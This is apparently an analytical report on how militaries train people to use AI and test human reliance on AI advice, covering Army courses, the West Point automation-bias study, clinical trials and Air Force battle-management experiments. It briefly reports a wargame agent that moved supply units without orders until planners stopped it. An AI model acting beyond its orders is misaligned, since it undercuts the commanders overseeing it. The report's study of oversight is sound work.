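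Newer career fields cover related work. *Army Software Factory NCOs become warrant officers* (Morris, 2026) reports that seven sergeants became software operations technicians in June 2026, after several selection interviews and 12 months of training and work in a software team. They mostly build applications for units. One of them, DJ Barroga, said that soldiers often had a different problem from the one their leaders reported. Spotting that difference is also a useful skill for anyone who investigates faults. In October, *Hundreds of soldiers transfer to newly created jobs in robotics and space* (Slayton, 2026) reported that the first ten soldiers had graduated as robotics technicians.

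### Officers and staffs

The Army created its AI officer specialty, 49B, on 31 October 2025. According to DefenseScoop (2025), officers could apply between 5 January and 6 February 2026 and were due to transfer by 1 October, but it was unclear how many the Army wanted. Officers in the specialty receive graduate-level training and practical experience in building, deploying and maintaining AI systems, according to the U.S. Army's *Army establishes new AI, machine learning career path for officers* (2025). The announcement does not give the length of the training or the standard officers must reach.

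Many more officers learn about AI at the Command and General Staff College in Kansas, which prepares mid-career officers for senior staff jobs. In spring 2026, 130 students took a new 48-hour elective called AI Basics, according to Hauck (2026), in *New Army Command and General Staff College course creates AI sharpshooters*. Nearly two-thirds had little or no experience using AI in operations. The students learned how language models work, and each built an agent (a program that uses a language model to carry out a set task) for use in their next unit. The instructors reported that everyone met the course objectives. The college planned to move some lessons into the core course that all students take.

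The college has also used AI in planning exercises. On 12 November 2025, 32 students in two groups wargamed a campaign in the Indo-Pacific, testing their plans turn by turn against an enemy's likely reactions. A language-model agent worked out the results of each turn. Students and faculty first had two hours of instruction on writing prompts and overriding the agent's output (Hauck, 2026, *US Army Command and General Staff College leads AI integration*).

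The two groups completed a combined nine turns in under three hours, while groups working by hand managed one or two, according to Small Wars Journal's *AI-Enabled Wargaming at the U.S. Army Command and General Staff College*. Each of the two groups may therefore have completed only four or five. Instructors and students who took part wrote the article. The agent detected a fuel shortage that the planners had missed. The planners raised the agent's estimates of enemy lethality and stopped it from moving supply units without orders.

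Each turn produced 800 to 1,200 words of results, which officers checked in huddles of 60 to 90 seconds. Reading 1,000 words takes about four minutes, so unless the officers had already read the results, they probably checked only what looked odd. The article does not report how many errors they missed. Planting errors and counting how many each group caught would improve the exercise.

| Programme | Length | Assessment | People trained |
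|---|---|---|---|
| Navy AI-user modules | Part of a six-week course | Quizzes, general test, job tasks | 26 |
| AI technicians | 32 weeks, originally 16 | Projects, knowledge tests, presentations | 59 in four years |
| Software operations technicians | 12 months | Interviews for selection; no final standard announced | 7 in June 2026 |
| 49B officers | Not announced | Not announced | Not announced |
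| AI Basics elective | 48 hours | Build an agent | 130 |
| November 2025 wargame | Two hours of instruction and a one-day exercise | No individual test reported | 32 |

Comparable figures for other countries are scarce. Writing from a French perspective in *Training as the Key Proving Ground for AI Enablement*, Delaporte (2026) argues that commanders and operators at every level should learn to question AI recommendations. She suggests using language models in exercises to explore more plans and their effects on supplies. She also warns that less experienced users may become dependent on the tools. She describes what France could do, but not a course with a set length or test.

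### System literacy

The courses above mostly teach students about software. Lieutenant Colonel Gwendolyn Bakx of the Joint Air Power Competence Centre, a multinational body in Germany that advises NATO, wants students to learn more about the organisation around the software. In *System Literacy*, Bakx (2026) defines the term as understanding which parts of the arrangement of people and technology matter for effective, responsible and ethical performance. These parts include procedures, staffing, incentives and informal shortcuts.

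If Hawley's account of the Patriot shootdown of the F/A-18 is correct, the tactical director could have understood the radar perfectly and still given the fatal order, because the danger came from a launcher procedure that commanders had improvised days earlier.

Bakx argues that AI changes when people can intervene. Some decisions move earlier, to when staff configure the system and choose its data, while others move later, to when someone must override it or recover from a mistake. She wants training to cover how AI learns and fails, how data quality affects operations, how to question uncertain outputs, and how to notice when a team trusts a system too much or too little. She says classroom teaching will not be enough, because people also need to experience ambiguity, time pressure and the differences between how designers expect a system to work and how it actually works.

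The idea is a useful correction to courses that teach only prompts and algorithms, but Bakx offers no test for the skill and no evidence that people who have it make fewer errors. The idea would also be easy to misuse. An analyst may understand that the night shift approves nominations without opening the footage because headquarters rewards speed, but only headquarters can change what it rewards. An examiner could still test part of this skill by giving students a case in which the model's output is correct and the unit's shortcut causes the error.

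### Literacy for everyone or expertise for a few

People disagree about whether forces should spread their limited training money widely or concentrate it. Cruickshank would train leaders and buyers first, then users and maintainers as systems arrive, and only a few experts. Experts are expensive, few military tasks need them, and their skills fade without use. Lieutenant Colonel Anthony Joyce, who helped create AI Basics, goes further, telling Hauck that if a million soldiers had these tools, the Army could become the world's largest software developer overnight.

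In an article for the Modern War Institute at West Point, Captain Nathaniel Fairbank argues that officers who know both AI and their original trade build the best tools, because infantry officers, for example, understand infantry problems. He therefore warns against moving all of them into the new AI specialty. Fairbank graduated from the Army's AI Scholars programme, which sends about 20 officers a year to a two-year graduate degree followed by two years at the Integration Center. Scholars built CamoGPT, a secure chatbot now widely used across the US military, and launched it two years before the Pentagon launched its own.

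He also argues that the Army is driving the scholars away. Each one costs more than $350,000, but the Army selected only four of the first seven it considered for on-time promotion to major, compared with more than 80 per cent of captains generally. The sample is small, and even if each scholar had an 80 per cent chance, four or fewer of the seven would be selected about 15 per cent of the time. His structural explanation is stronger. The programme and the other steps required for promotion take at least five and a half years, but officers have only about four and a half. Scholars at the Integration Center also compete with each other for top ratings, which a senior officer can give to no more than half of them.

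No study compares the two approaches, but wide training may increase the need for specialists. If 130 graduates each take an agent to a new unit, somebody has to update each agent when doctrine changes and repair it after its creator moves on. A 48-hour course probably does not prepare the next officer to do that. The Army therefore seems to need maintainers most urgently, and it will need some experts to train them.

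### Learning to plan with AI or without it

The other disagreement is about when students should start using AI. The wargame's organisers wanted AI to be the default in every planning exercise at the college from the 2026–27 academic year. They argued that faster turns let students explore more options and find risks earlier, and that rivals such as China already use AI in planning. Students at the Marine Corps Command and Staff College have also used a language model in several planning exercises, according to War on the Rocks.

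In *A Guide to Collaborating With AI in the Military Classroom*, Matthew Woessner (2025) agrees that students must learn to use AI, but he also wants them to master reading, writing, research and reasoning without it. He proposes regular checkpoints at which students work unaided. At the Army War College, he noticed that students who readily challenged their classmates deferred to AI on controversial questions. He also points out that experienced academics can use AI well because they have decades of knowledge to check it against. Bainbridge had the same worry about automated plants that relied on the skills of former manual operators.

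According to Small Wars Journal's *Enabling Decision Dominance through Human-Machine Teaming* (2025), instructors at the staff college want students to understand the planning process before they use AI to speed it up, but they also introduce AI tools early in the year. It is therefore unclear whether students learn the process first.

Another experiment at the college shows why staffs will be tempted to skip the manual work. *Enhancing Mission Analysis* (Small Wars Journal, 2026) reports that fourteen students took about five hours to analyse a mission by hand, or about 70 person-hours, while two students with AI agents took two hours, or 4 person-hours. It rated the AI team's briefing 60 per cent equivalent to the human one, or 90 per cent excluding slides that relied heavily on maps and other graphics. The AI briefing had clearer mission statements but lacked risk assessments, because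 nobody had told the agents to include them. Similarity to the human briefing is a poor measure of quality, since a better answer would lower the score as much as a worse one.

The paper acknowledges that junior officers may lose skill if they hand over running estimates, the assessments that each staff section keeps up to date, to AI. It argues that good training and human checks reduce this risk, and that AI frees people for more creative work. The experiment did not test this, since the two students did not plan without AI afterwards.

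One unit found AI most valuable for planning tasks that involved much clerical labour and little conceptual judgement, according to an article for the Modern War Institute that counts running estimates as supporting labour. That may be right for an experienced planner, but preparing running estimates may also give less experienced staff practice in judgement. A new captain may learn how fast a brigade uses fuel by working out the estimate several times, and could struggle to notice a wrong figure without having done so.

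Introducing AI early, with regular unaided practice, seems safest until someone measures how much skill students lose. *Change or Just Cheating?* (Devine and Graham, 2026) says AI has made cheating pervasive in military education, so the unaided work needs supervision. To compare methods, a college could randomly assign some groups to plan by hand for the first term and others to use AI from the start. At the end of the year, every group would plan once with an AI agent that contained planted errors and once without the agent.

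## The West Point experiment on reliance on AI advice

In May 2025, 236 cadets at the US Military Academy at West Point identified aircraft in pictures and then received advice, supposedly from an AI system or a human analyst. Kahn and colleagues compared the cadets with 702 young members of the public and found that the cadets accepted wrong AI advice less than half as often as the public did. Kahn and colleagues suggest that military education may be part of the reason. The experiment is one of the few that measure how military people use AI advice, but it did not test training, and the difference could have other causes.

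### The task

All the cadets were taking a compulsory course in international relations, so they came from every field of study at the academy. The course director invited 529 cadets, and 45 per cent completed the survey in return for bonus points worth 0.1 per cent of the course. The comparison group came from a 2022 survey of about 9,000 adults in nine countries (Australia, Britain, China, France, Japan, Russia, South Korea, Sweden and the United States), which Horowitz and Kahn had used in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2023). Kahn and colleagues kept only the respondents who were 25 or younger and had attended university.

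Respondents had to decide whether an aircraft belonged to their own country's military or to an adversary's. They had a guide to three features: the taper of the wings, the shape of the wing tips and the shape of the tail. They first did five practice rounds with immediate feedback and no time limit. In the ten rounds that followed, they had seven or ten seconds per round, and part of the aircraft was obscured. In the five harder rounds, an obstruction could hide one feature completely, so respondents could not always confirm the answer from the picture.

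After each answer, respondents usually saw a recommendation and could change their mind. Eight of the nine conditions combined the type of adviser (AI algorithm or human analyst), a description of the adviser, and advice that was either correct or incorrect. The adviser was described either as having "undergone extensive testing and training" for this task or as still being tested and trained. In the ninth condition, respondents learned that their team could not reach them, and their first answer stood.

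The researchers chose the condition at random, and each came up about equally often, so the advice was right only about half the time, however well tested the adviser was said to be. In a choice between two answers, such advice is no better than a coin toss, and respondents would have lost nothing by ignoring all of it. The experiment can show how easily people give up a right answer, but not how well they would use a system that is right nine times in ten.

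### What the cadets did with the advice

Cadets changed their answer in 14 per cent of the rounds in which they received advice, compared with 23 per cent for the public. The paper also gives rates of 6.5 and 11.6 per cent for what seems to be the same comparison, without explaining the difference. In both sets, the cadets' rate is roughly 60 per cent of the public's.

The cadets paid more attention to how well the adviser had been tested than to whether it was a machine. On the lower set of figures, they changed 8.5 per cent of their answers after advice from a well-tested adviser and 4.6 per cent after advice from one still being tested. The public's rates hardly differed between the two conditions. Kahn and colleagues see this as a sign that cadets match their confidence to the evidence. That is sensible, although in this experiment the description of the adviser's testing was unrelated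 to whether the advice was right.

To measure errors, Kahn and colleagues used only the easier rounds with AI advice, in which respondents could check the answer from the picture.

| Measure | Cadets | Public |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers in practice | 77% | 52% |
| Changed answer after any advice | 14% | 23% |
| Accepted wrong AI advice, as a share of all easier rounds with AI advice | 3.9% (20 of 516) | 9.0% (143 of 1,592) |
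| Accepted wrong AI advice, as a share of rounds with wrong advice (regression estimate) | 8.3% | 18.2% |
| "Algorithm aversion", as a share of all easier rounds with AI advice | 44.4% (229 of 516) | 45.1% (718 of 1,592) |

The two rates for accepting wrong advice differ mainly because the lower one also counts rounds in which the advice was right. The regression uses only the 870 rounds with wrong advice across both groups, and adjusts for practice score, AI background, attitudes to AI, age and sex. Its 95 per cent confidence intervals run from 4.4 to 12.1 per cent for cadets and from 15.0 to 21.3 per cent for the public, so the gap between the groups is unlikely to be due to chance alone. A second, linear regression put the gap at 10.5 percentage points. None of the other factors made a statistically significant difference in either regression.

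The result on algorithm aversion is much less reliable. Kahn and colleagues report that both groups rejected correct advice at about the same rate, and far more often than they accepted wrong advice. But about 258 of the cadets' 516 rounds should have had correct advice. To reject it 229 times, cadets would have had to start with the wrong answer in almost nine of every ten such rounds, after getting 77 per cent right in practice. The count probably includes cadets who already had the right answer, saw that the AI agreed, and kept it, which would make it a poor measure of aversion.

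### Counting both kinds of error in 100 recommendations

Analysts who rarely change their answers can appear to have good judgement when they don't. Suppose three analysts each classify 100 vehicles and then see an AI system's recommendation for each one. The system agrees with them on 60 vehicles, all classified correctly. They disagree on the other 40, where the system is right about 30 and the analyst about 10. An ideal analyst would change only the 30 wrong answers.

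| Analyst | Answers changed | Wrong advice accepted | Right advice rejected | Final errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 14 | 4 of 10 | 20 of 30 | 24 |
| B | 14 | 0 of 10 | 16 of 30 | 16 |
| C | 23 | 1 of 10 | 8 of 30 | 9 |

A and B changed the same number of answers, but A made 50% more errors than B. C was the only one to make fewer errors than the system, which was wrong 10 times, but C also changed the most answers and could look gullible to a supervisor who saw only that figure. If the supervisor counted every correct recommendation that did not change an answer as a rejection, which seems to be how the West Point figures were calculated, C would have 68 rejections and even the ideal analyst would have 60.

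Other researchers have avoided this problem by choosing their denominators more carefully. *Adjust for Trust* (2025) left out every case in which a person's first answer already matched the AI's, because people almost always keep an answer the AI agrees with. It found that people with high trust in the AI accepted more wrong advice, while people with low trust rejected more right advice. Telling operators to trust a system less may therefore reduce the first error but increase the second. To measure automation bias alone, *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a pathology study, uses cases in which wrong advice overturns a correct first judgement, such as A's four.

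*AI, Take the Wheel* (2026) reports on teams that answered questions with AI help. The teams missed 3.9 per cent of their opportunities to adopt a correct AI answer, and wrong advice misled them in 1.7 per cent of the cases where they had started out right. But when one AI agreed with a team's wrong answer, the team missed 64.5 per cent of its opportunities to correct it. Staffs that use several models could face the same problem, much as two Patriot batteries seemed to confirm each other's false track in 2003.

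Combining the two errors into one score can also hide what has changed. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) reports an experiment in which a display that showed more of the AI's reasoning raised the share of appropriate decisions from 61.8 to 66.9 per cent. The share rose because people followed the AI more often and it was right 75 per cent of the time. They had not become better at telling right advice from wrong. With a less accurate AI, the same change in behaviour could have lowered the score.

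### Why a little knowledge of AI may increase reliance

Psychologists have found that beginners often overrate their understanding of a subject, a form of the Dunning-Kruger effect. In the nine-country survey, Horowitz and Kahn expected the same pattern with AI. They thought people who knew nothing about AI would distrust it, people who knew a little would trust it too much, and people who knew a lot would judge it best. They gave each respondent an AI background score between 0 and 1, based on knowledge, familiarity and experience.

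The results broadly matched this expectation. The estimated chance of changing an answer after AI advice was 20 per cent for people with the lowest background score. It rose to 25 per cent in the middle of the scale and fell to 16 per cent at the top. These figures count every change of answer, whether the advice was right or wrong, so they measure willingness to follow advice more than automation bias.

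The fall at the top is also less certain than the rise. Only 25 of the 9,016 respondents answered both knowledge questions correctly, and nobody's background score was above 0.9. At that score the published coefficients give about 19 per cent, and they give 16 per cent only at a score of 1.0. The respondents who had done badly in practice provide better evidence that knowledge helps. When AI advice led them to switch between a right and a wrong answer, the share of switches from wrong to right rose from about 50 per cent to nearly 70 per cent as AI background increased.

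A short introduction to AI could therefore make some people more willing to follow its advice before they are better at judging it. Each person took the survey only once, so it cannot show that individuals go through these stages as they learn.

Kahn and colleagues argue that the cadets were further along this curve than the public, with an average background score of 0.41 against 0.25. But the position of the peak, where reliance is highest, is uncertain. In the raw averages, it is at about 0.22, which would put most cadets well past it. In the regression, it is at 1.289 ÷ (2 × 1.547), or about 0.42, which would put the average cadet almost exactly at the peak. Kahn and colleagues also used different weights for the cadets' scores, so neither comparison is exact.

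### Did training make the cadets better?

West Point teaches all its cadets about military technology and working with machines, and they seem to have learned some caution. They were more enthusiastic than the public about AI's benefits, but more of them disagreed than agreed that AI is more accurate than people, by a margin of about 7 percentage points, whereas the public agreed by about 27 points. Kahn and colleagues think the academy's training probably contributed to these results but concede that they cannot prove it.

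The cadets were not randomly assigned to West Point. The academy selects them, and fewer than half of those invited took part. The comparison group came from nine countries, and the regression does not adjust for country. The surveys were three years apart, and chatbots came into everyday use in that time. Kahn and colleagues respond that the aircraft task had not changed and that the average person probably still knew little about AI. Yet they attribute some of the cadets' higher AI scores to greater exposure to AI tools since 2022, and the public has had that exposure too.

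Skill at the task may explain more than any of this. The public's practice score of 52 per cent is barely better than guessing between two answers. A cadet who has recognised the tail has good reason to stick with an answer, while someone who is guessing has little. Members of the public in the nine-country survey showed the same tendency. Those who got every practice round right later changed 18 per cent of their answers after AI advice, while those who got none right changed more than 25 per cent.

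The regression is the best evidence against this explanation, because the cadets still did better after adjustment for practice scores. But five practice rounds are too few to measure skill well. Someone guessing every time has an even chance of getting at least three right. Among the 9,000 respondents, practice scores had a standard deviation of 1.21 correct answers, compared with about 1.12 from pure guessing. Most of the variation was therefore luck, so adjusting for these scores would remove only a small part of the effect of skill. The same regression counts against the idea that AI education helped, because AI background did not predict who accepted wrong advice either.

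Studies of other professions also suggest that skill partly protects people from wrong advice. In *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis* (2025), wrong AI feedback lowered radiography students' accuracy by 9.6 per cent and qualified radiographers' by 4.3 per cent. A review, *Augmentation or erosion?* (2026), describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions presented as coming from an AI. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of correct ratings fell from 80 to 20 per cent among inexperienced readers and from 82 to 46 per cent among very experienced ones. In *AI Knows Best?* (2025), a study of tutoring decisions, experts accepted fewer of the AI's wrong suggestions than novices did but also rejected more of its right ones.

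Kahn and colleagues also acknowledge that their design could detect only errors of commission, since respondents never had to notice something the AI had omitted. Nor could they separate distrust of the AI from confidence in one's own answer. They recommend similar tests with sergeants, mid-career officers and members of other services, who may behave differently. They also note that a command could order its staff to trust an AI system more than its accuracy warrants, which a test of individual judgement would not reveal.

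### Practice with an aid that fails

Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey (2008), psychologists at the Berlin Institute of Technology, tested training more directly in *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control* by randomly choosing which trainees would see an automated aid fail. After a four-hour session learning to find and manage faults by hand, engineering students supervised a simulated spacecraft life-support system. An automated aid raised an alarm when something broke, diagnosed the fault and recommended a repair.

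The experimenters told all participants that the aid could fail and that they should check it. During training, the aid worked perfectly for half of the participants and missed two of ten faults for the others, and the experimenters made sure the second group knew about the misses. Everyone then worked with the aid for another 100 minutes, during which it missed two faults and, at the end, gave one false diagnosis.

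At the first missed fault, 80 per cent of the students who had only heard a warning failed to notice the problem in time, compared with 18 per cent of those who had practised with missed faults. At the second, the figures were 22 and 18 per cent. The first group had apparently learned from one failure during the test what the others had learned in training. The analysis included only 23 students, so the exact percentages are uncertain, but the first difference is too large to dismiss easily.

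The practice did not reduce the other kind of error. When the aid gave its false diagnosis, 74 per cent of the students ordered the wrong repair, with almost no difference between the groups. Bahner and colleagues summarise an earlier experiment in which the laboratory trained people with false diagnoses instead. Those trainees checked later diagnoses more thoroughly, but they did not monitor the system more closely when the aid was silent. In both cases, trainees became warier only of the function that had failed during training.

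For a targeting staff, this suggests that practice with false flags may not prepare analysts to look for launchers the software has missed. Instructors would need to include both kinds of error, and probably other failures, such as an outdated map or two reports from one source. Hawley and colleagues similarly warned against training Patriot crews to recognise only the accidents of 2003.

A larger experiment found a clearer effect on commission errors. *Misuse of automation* (Reichenbach, Onnasch and Manzey, 2010) tested 88 students on a similar simulation. Half of them met a false diagnosis at the start of the test session, after training in which the aid had always been right. When the aid gave a false diagnosis at the end, 2 of these 44 students followed it, compared with 9 of the 44 who had not seen it fail. All 88 had been warned to check every diagnosis. The early failure came during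 the test session, so the result is not direct evidence about training, but an instructor could stage the same experience.

Five of the 11 students who accepted the false diagnosis had opened all the information that contradicted it, so checking more did not always help. Most of those five seemed to have looked at the information without taking it in. An analyst could similarly open the drone footage, as the procedure requires, and still not notice that the supposed launcher is a hay trailer. A log of opened windows would record this as a complete check, so an examiner would learn more by asking the analyst what the footage showed.

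Trust also partly recovered after a failure. In the group that worked longest with the aid, trust ratings fell sharply after the early false diagnosis, then rose as the aid continued to give correct ones, but stayed below those of students who had seen no failure. The group that saw the failure kept checking more thoroughly for the whole session, but the session lasted only two hours. Neither experiment shows whether the extra checking would continue through six months of good results in a headquarters.

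Parasuraman and Manzey (2010) reviewed such research in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* and concluded that automation bias affects both experts and novices and "cannot be prevented by training or instructions". The Berlin results are compatible with this if "prevented" means eliminated. Practice with failures reduced some errors considerably, but a warning alone left many people unprepared.

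### Tests with professionals and current AI

Much of the recent evidence about professionals comes from doctors. In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (2025), 44 physicians in Pakistan diagnosed six written cases, with the option of consulting ChatGPT's recommendations. All had completed 20 hours of AI training, which covered how to evaluate AI output critically. For half of the physicians, the researchers planted errors in three of the six recommendations. About 70 per cent of participants consulted ChatGPT, according to NEJM Clinician.

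The physicians who received flawed recommendations scored 73 per cent for diagnostic reasoning, and the others scored 85 per cent. After adjustment, the gap was 14 percentage points. Twenty hours of instruction did not fully protect these doctors from flawed advice, but the trial cannot show whether it helped, because there was no untrained group. The course was also mostly about language models in general, so it may have given the doctors little practice at catching this system's mistakes.

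The West Point experiment could not test how an AI system can mislead people by failing to flag something, but research with radiologists has shown this effect. *Mammogram Interpretation and AI Automation Bias* (Hall, 2026) describes a study in which radiologists read 60 mammograms, including 14 with false-negative AI results. In what appears to be the same study, the radiologists' median detection rate fell from 71 to 39 per cent when the AI missed a cancer, according to AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* (2026). They also spent less time looking at those cases. Analysts who search drone footage after software has marked it could easily spend less time on an unmarked field and miss something in it.

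None of these trials randomly assigned professionals to practise with AI failures. The evidence for this training still comes mostly from studies using students and a simulated spacecraft, so a force that adopts the training should measure both kinds of error before and after it.

A trial with professionals gives better support for changing the display. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* (2026), 72 physicians trained in AI assessed six cases with ChatGPT's help, and three of the recommendations contained serious errors. Half of the physicians also saw the model's accuracy on a standard test and a coloured traffic light for each recommendation, based on ratings by three other AI models. They scored 7.6 percentage points higher than the rest, although the confidence interval is wide, from 1.4 to 13.9. A headquarters could try something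 similar, but models trained on similar images may all mistake the same hay trailer for a launcher, and the display would then show a green light for a wrong identification.

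## The US Air Force's battle-management experiments of 2025

In 2025 the US Air Force ran three experiments in which battle managers solved simulated combat problems with and without AI software that developers wrote during the event. In the best-known result, 97 per cent of the best AI tool's plans were workable, compared with 48 per cent of the plans people made. The experiments are good evidence that software can generate options far faster than people. They are much weaker evidence on whether a person and the software together make better decisions, because the Air Force has mostly published separate figures for people and software.

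The Air Force calls the series the Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming, or DASH. The 805th Combat Training Squadron, from Nellis Air Force Base, hosts it in an unclassified office in Las Vegas, which makes it easier for companies and allies to take part. Each round covers one type of decision from a model that splits command and control into 52 decisions, 13 of them in battle management, according to DefenseScoop's *Air Force putting AI-based model for battle management decisions through its paces*.

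Battle managers first work through a scenario with the tools they use at their home stations. Developers then spend two weeks writing software for that one decision and trying it in similar scenarios. In DefenseScoop's *Air Force experimenting with AI microservices during new battle management wargame series*, Lieutenant Colonel Wesley Schultz, the squadron's director of operations, described this as an experiment rather than a test that people expect to pass.

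### The three rounds

In April, US and Canadian battle managers had to decide which actions, such as a strike, rescue or resupply, were possible, permitted and desirable for something on the battlefield. Their average decision time fell to a seventh with the software, according to *Air Force DASH sprint pioneers human-machine teaming for faster battle management decisions* (Henley, 2025). Henley, who writes for the Air Force's public affairs staff, also quotes an official as saying that the software responded to more than twice as many problems as people alone and generated three times as many valid solutions. Of these figures, only the decision time measures people and software working together. The Air Force does not seem to have published an equivalent figure for the later rounds.

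In July, the task was to choose the best available weapon for a target. Major General Robert Claude told reporters that operators took about 16 minutes to produce three options, while the software produced ten in roughly eight seconds (Breaking Defense, *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can*, 2025). By his figures, the software was about 120 times faster and produced about three times as many options. But Colonel John Ohlund, who directs the team that leads the series, said the machines were 16 times faster and produced 30 times as many solutions (DefenseScoop, *AI tools accelerated battle management decisions during latest Air Force DASH wargame*). The two officers may have been describing different tools or runs.

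Their accounts of errors also differ in tone. Ohlund said the software made about as many errors as people did. The War Zone's *Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations* reports that Claude said some of the options would not have worked, such as an infrared-guided weapon proposed for use in cloudy weather. They could both be right if people made just as many mistakes. Ohlund also projected that one fix would have raised the share of valid recommendations from one company's tool from about 70 per cent to more than 90.

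In September, American, Canadian and British operators had to produce complete courses of action, such as a plan for moving aircraft whose base had been damaged. People typically took around 19 minutes and the software took less than one, according to *Human-machine teaming in battle management* (Henley, 2026).

| | April 2025 | July 2025 | September 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decision | What to do about an object | Which weapon to use | Full course of action |
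| Developers | Four companies, one Air Force team | Six companies, one Air Force team | Six companies, one Air Force team |
| Time, people alone | Not published | About 16 minutes | About 19 minutes |
| Time, software alone | Not published | About 8 seconds | Under 1 minute |
| Time, people with software | One-seventh of the time without it | Not published | Not published |
| Quality | Errors "on par" with people's | Errors similar to people's; one tool about 70% valid | Best tool 97% workable; people 48% |

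### Why the comparison favoured the software

The 97 per cent is the best tool's score, while the 48 per cent appears to be an overall figure for people. The Air Force has not published the other tools' scores or the number of plans each percentage is based on.

Ohlund listed further caveats in Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in ‘battle management’ experiment* (2026). The organisers deliberately put operators under stress and gave them unfamiliar problems involving space, cyber and naval forces. Most operators had trained only for air operations, and one airman with two years' training had no experience of electronic warfare. The operators also had to use unclassified substitutes for their usual networks and data. People and software received the same briefing of about 20 pages, but people forgot parts of it. The company with the best tool had reformatted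 the spreadsheets and translated the written guidance so that its software could use them.

Stress and unfamiliar problems are fair test conditions in themselves, since a real war would bring both. The data preparation is harder to justify, because a maintainer in a headquarters would have to do that work whenever the guidance changed. Any comparison of speed should include the time it takes.

It is also unclear how strictly the Air Force marked the plans, because it has not published its criteria for a workable plan or said whether the markers knew which plans came from people. The squadron that analyses the results also supplied one of the software teams. That does not mean the marking was biased, but the organisers could easily remove the doubt by hiding the source of each plan from the markers.

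Ohlund said his team saw no hallucinations (invented or irrelevant outputs) in September. A plan can fail without hallucinations, as the July weather error shows. The September simulation could not fully include weather, so staff manually announced effects such as airfield closures. The software may therefore not have been tested on the kind of problem it got wrong in July.

### The time it takes to check

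If a battle manager needed one minute to check each of the ten options that the software produced in July, the whole process would take ten minutes and eight seconds, compared with 16 minutes by hand. The battle manager and software together would be about 1.6 times faster than a person working by hand, although the software alone was 120 times faster. Two companies' tools each generated more than 6,000 solutions for about 20 problems, or about 300 per problem. At the same rate, checking 300 solutions would take five hours.

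A battle manager would not check every option, because the tools ranked their options and often gave reasons. The manager could look at only the top three. The most useful figure would then be how often those three are sound, which the Air Force has not published.

A more accurate tool also changes the checker's task. If 70 per cent of options are valid, about three in ten are bad, and an operator soon learns to look for them. If 97 per cent are valid and errors are independent, a list of ten has roughly a one-in-four chance of containing any bad option. The operator may then see several clean lists before a bad option appears, and people tend to stop checking during such runs.

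First Lieutenant Ashley Nguyen, who took part in September, was sceptical at first but came to trust the software, and described some of its outputs as "80% solutions". Henley presents this growing trust as a success, but that depends on whether operators still rejected the bad plans, and nobody has reported whether they did. The data may exist, because researchers from the Air Force's 711th Human Performance Wing recorded operators' performance, workload and teamwork in July, according to Henley's *Air Force experiments with AI, boosts battle management speed and accuracy*. The July demonstrations also compared people alone with people using the software, so the Air Force could probably publish the missing comparison without running another experiment.

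### How operators and developers changed the tools

Developers often sat next to the battle managers during 45-minute practice runs. They asked what code names meant and what each crew member did, and changed the software in response. Some developers ran the scenario themselves while airmen coached them. Captain Steven Mohan, one of the battle managers, told DefenseScoop that this taught the companies to "speak the language" of the crews. The practice runs also exposed faults, such as tools that failed to recognise a particular message.

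The July scenarios included Army missile defences, Navy destroyers and satellites. Staff Sergeant Jacob Mucheberger realised that a satellite might sometimes do the job of a reconnaissance aircraft without putting a crew in danger, but admitted to lacking the training to make full use of other services' systems. Software may be most useful when it suggests weapons an operator has never studied, but the operator will then find it harder to notice a bad suggestion. A force that wants such suggestions has to teach battle managers about those weapons or give them someone to ask.

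Working this closely probably made the tools better, but it also makes the results harder to interpret. The operators used software they had helped shape, on scenarios similar to those they had practised. They had also done the manual run first, so some of the improvement may have come from practice, although practice alone seems unlikely to explain a sevenfold difference. Henley reports that the April tools needed minimal training, but a battle manager who had not spent two weeks with the developers might need more.

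### The Army's trials with soldiers

The US Army has been trying out AI in the field under Next Generation Command and Control, its programme to give units new command software based on commercial technology. In the Ivy Sting exercises at Fort Carson, Colorado, the 4th Infantry Division trained models to review sensor data and nominate targets, and the commander decided whether to order a fire mission. In the December 2025 exercise, the division spread its command post across several sites and artillery soldiers practised without live ammunition, according to *Army teams with industry to refine AI potential supporting command and control* (Heininger, 2025). The 25th Infantry Division runs a similar series of exercises.

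These Army exercises are more realistic than the Air Force's experiments in a Las Vegas office, because soldiers use the software in the units that will receive it and have to cope with limited computing power and weak networks. But unlike the Air Force, the Army has not published performance figures, and Heininger reports no decision times, error rates or comparison with soldiers working without AI.

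The Army also wants soldiers to be able to adjust models in the field. This could help a unit that moves from desert to forest, but two divisions could end up with models that make different mistakes. A soldier who qualified with one division would then need at least a short test after moving to the other.

Course-of-action software for the Army is at an earlier stage. *AGAMOTTO* (Corbett, 2026) describes a tool, still under development, that would let commanders simulate different plans during an operation.

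### When software carries out many steps

In May 2026 the Air Force linked three tools from different companies, one to identify objects, one to match weapons to them and one to write courses of action. Captain Adam Sochia said a team that had needed 50 minutes to an hour for one task could now complete five or six in that time, according to DefenseScoop's *Air Force, Space Force combine multiple AI tools in latest battle management*. This is one participant's estimate after a week's practice. Linking tools also compounds their errors. If each of the three is right 90 per cent of the time and their errors are independent, all three will be right only 73 per cent of the time.

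Agentic software goes further by choosing its own steps. Given a goal, it may decide which sensors to query, call other programs, remember earlier work and delegate tasks to other AI agents. In *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control*, Richard, Frase and colleagues (2026) reviewed 240 published testing practices, mostly American, British and NATO. They found that these practices rest on eight assumptions that agentic software weakens. Testers assume, for example, that evidence stays valid until someone changes the software, but an agent with a memory can start behaving differently without any change to its code. They also assume that an operator has enough understanding, authority and time to stop the system. Richard and colleagues based their conclusions on documents and interviews rather than experiments, and they acknowledge that classified programmes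 may have solved some of these problems.

#### What the operator must be able to inspect

Operators need to see how the software reached its answer as well as the answer. Richard and colleagues imagine a planning system that assigns supply, strikes and reconnaissance to three separate agents. Each returns a sound plan, but the plans assume different timetables and positions for the same forces. Staff officers would probably have noticed the conflict when they talked to each other. An operator who sees only the combined plan may miss it, so the display should list the main assumptions behind each part.

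In another of their scenarios, an officer takes over the watch, and the software shows a picture that mixes sensor observations with inferences it made from earlier observations. The officer needs to be able to tell the two apart.

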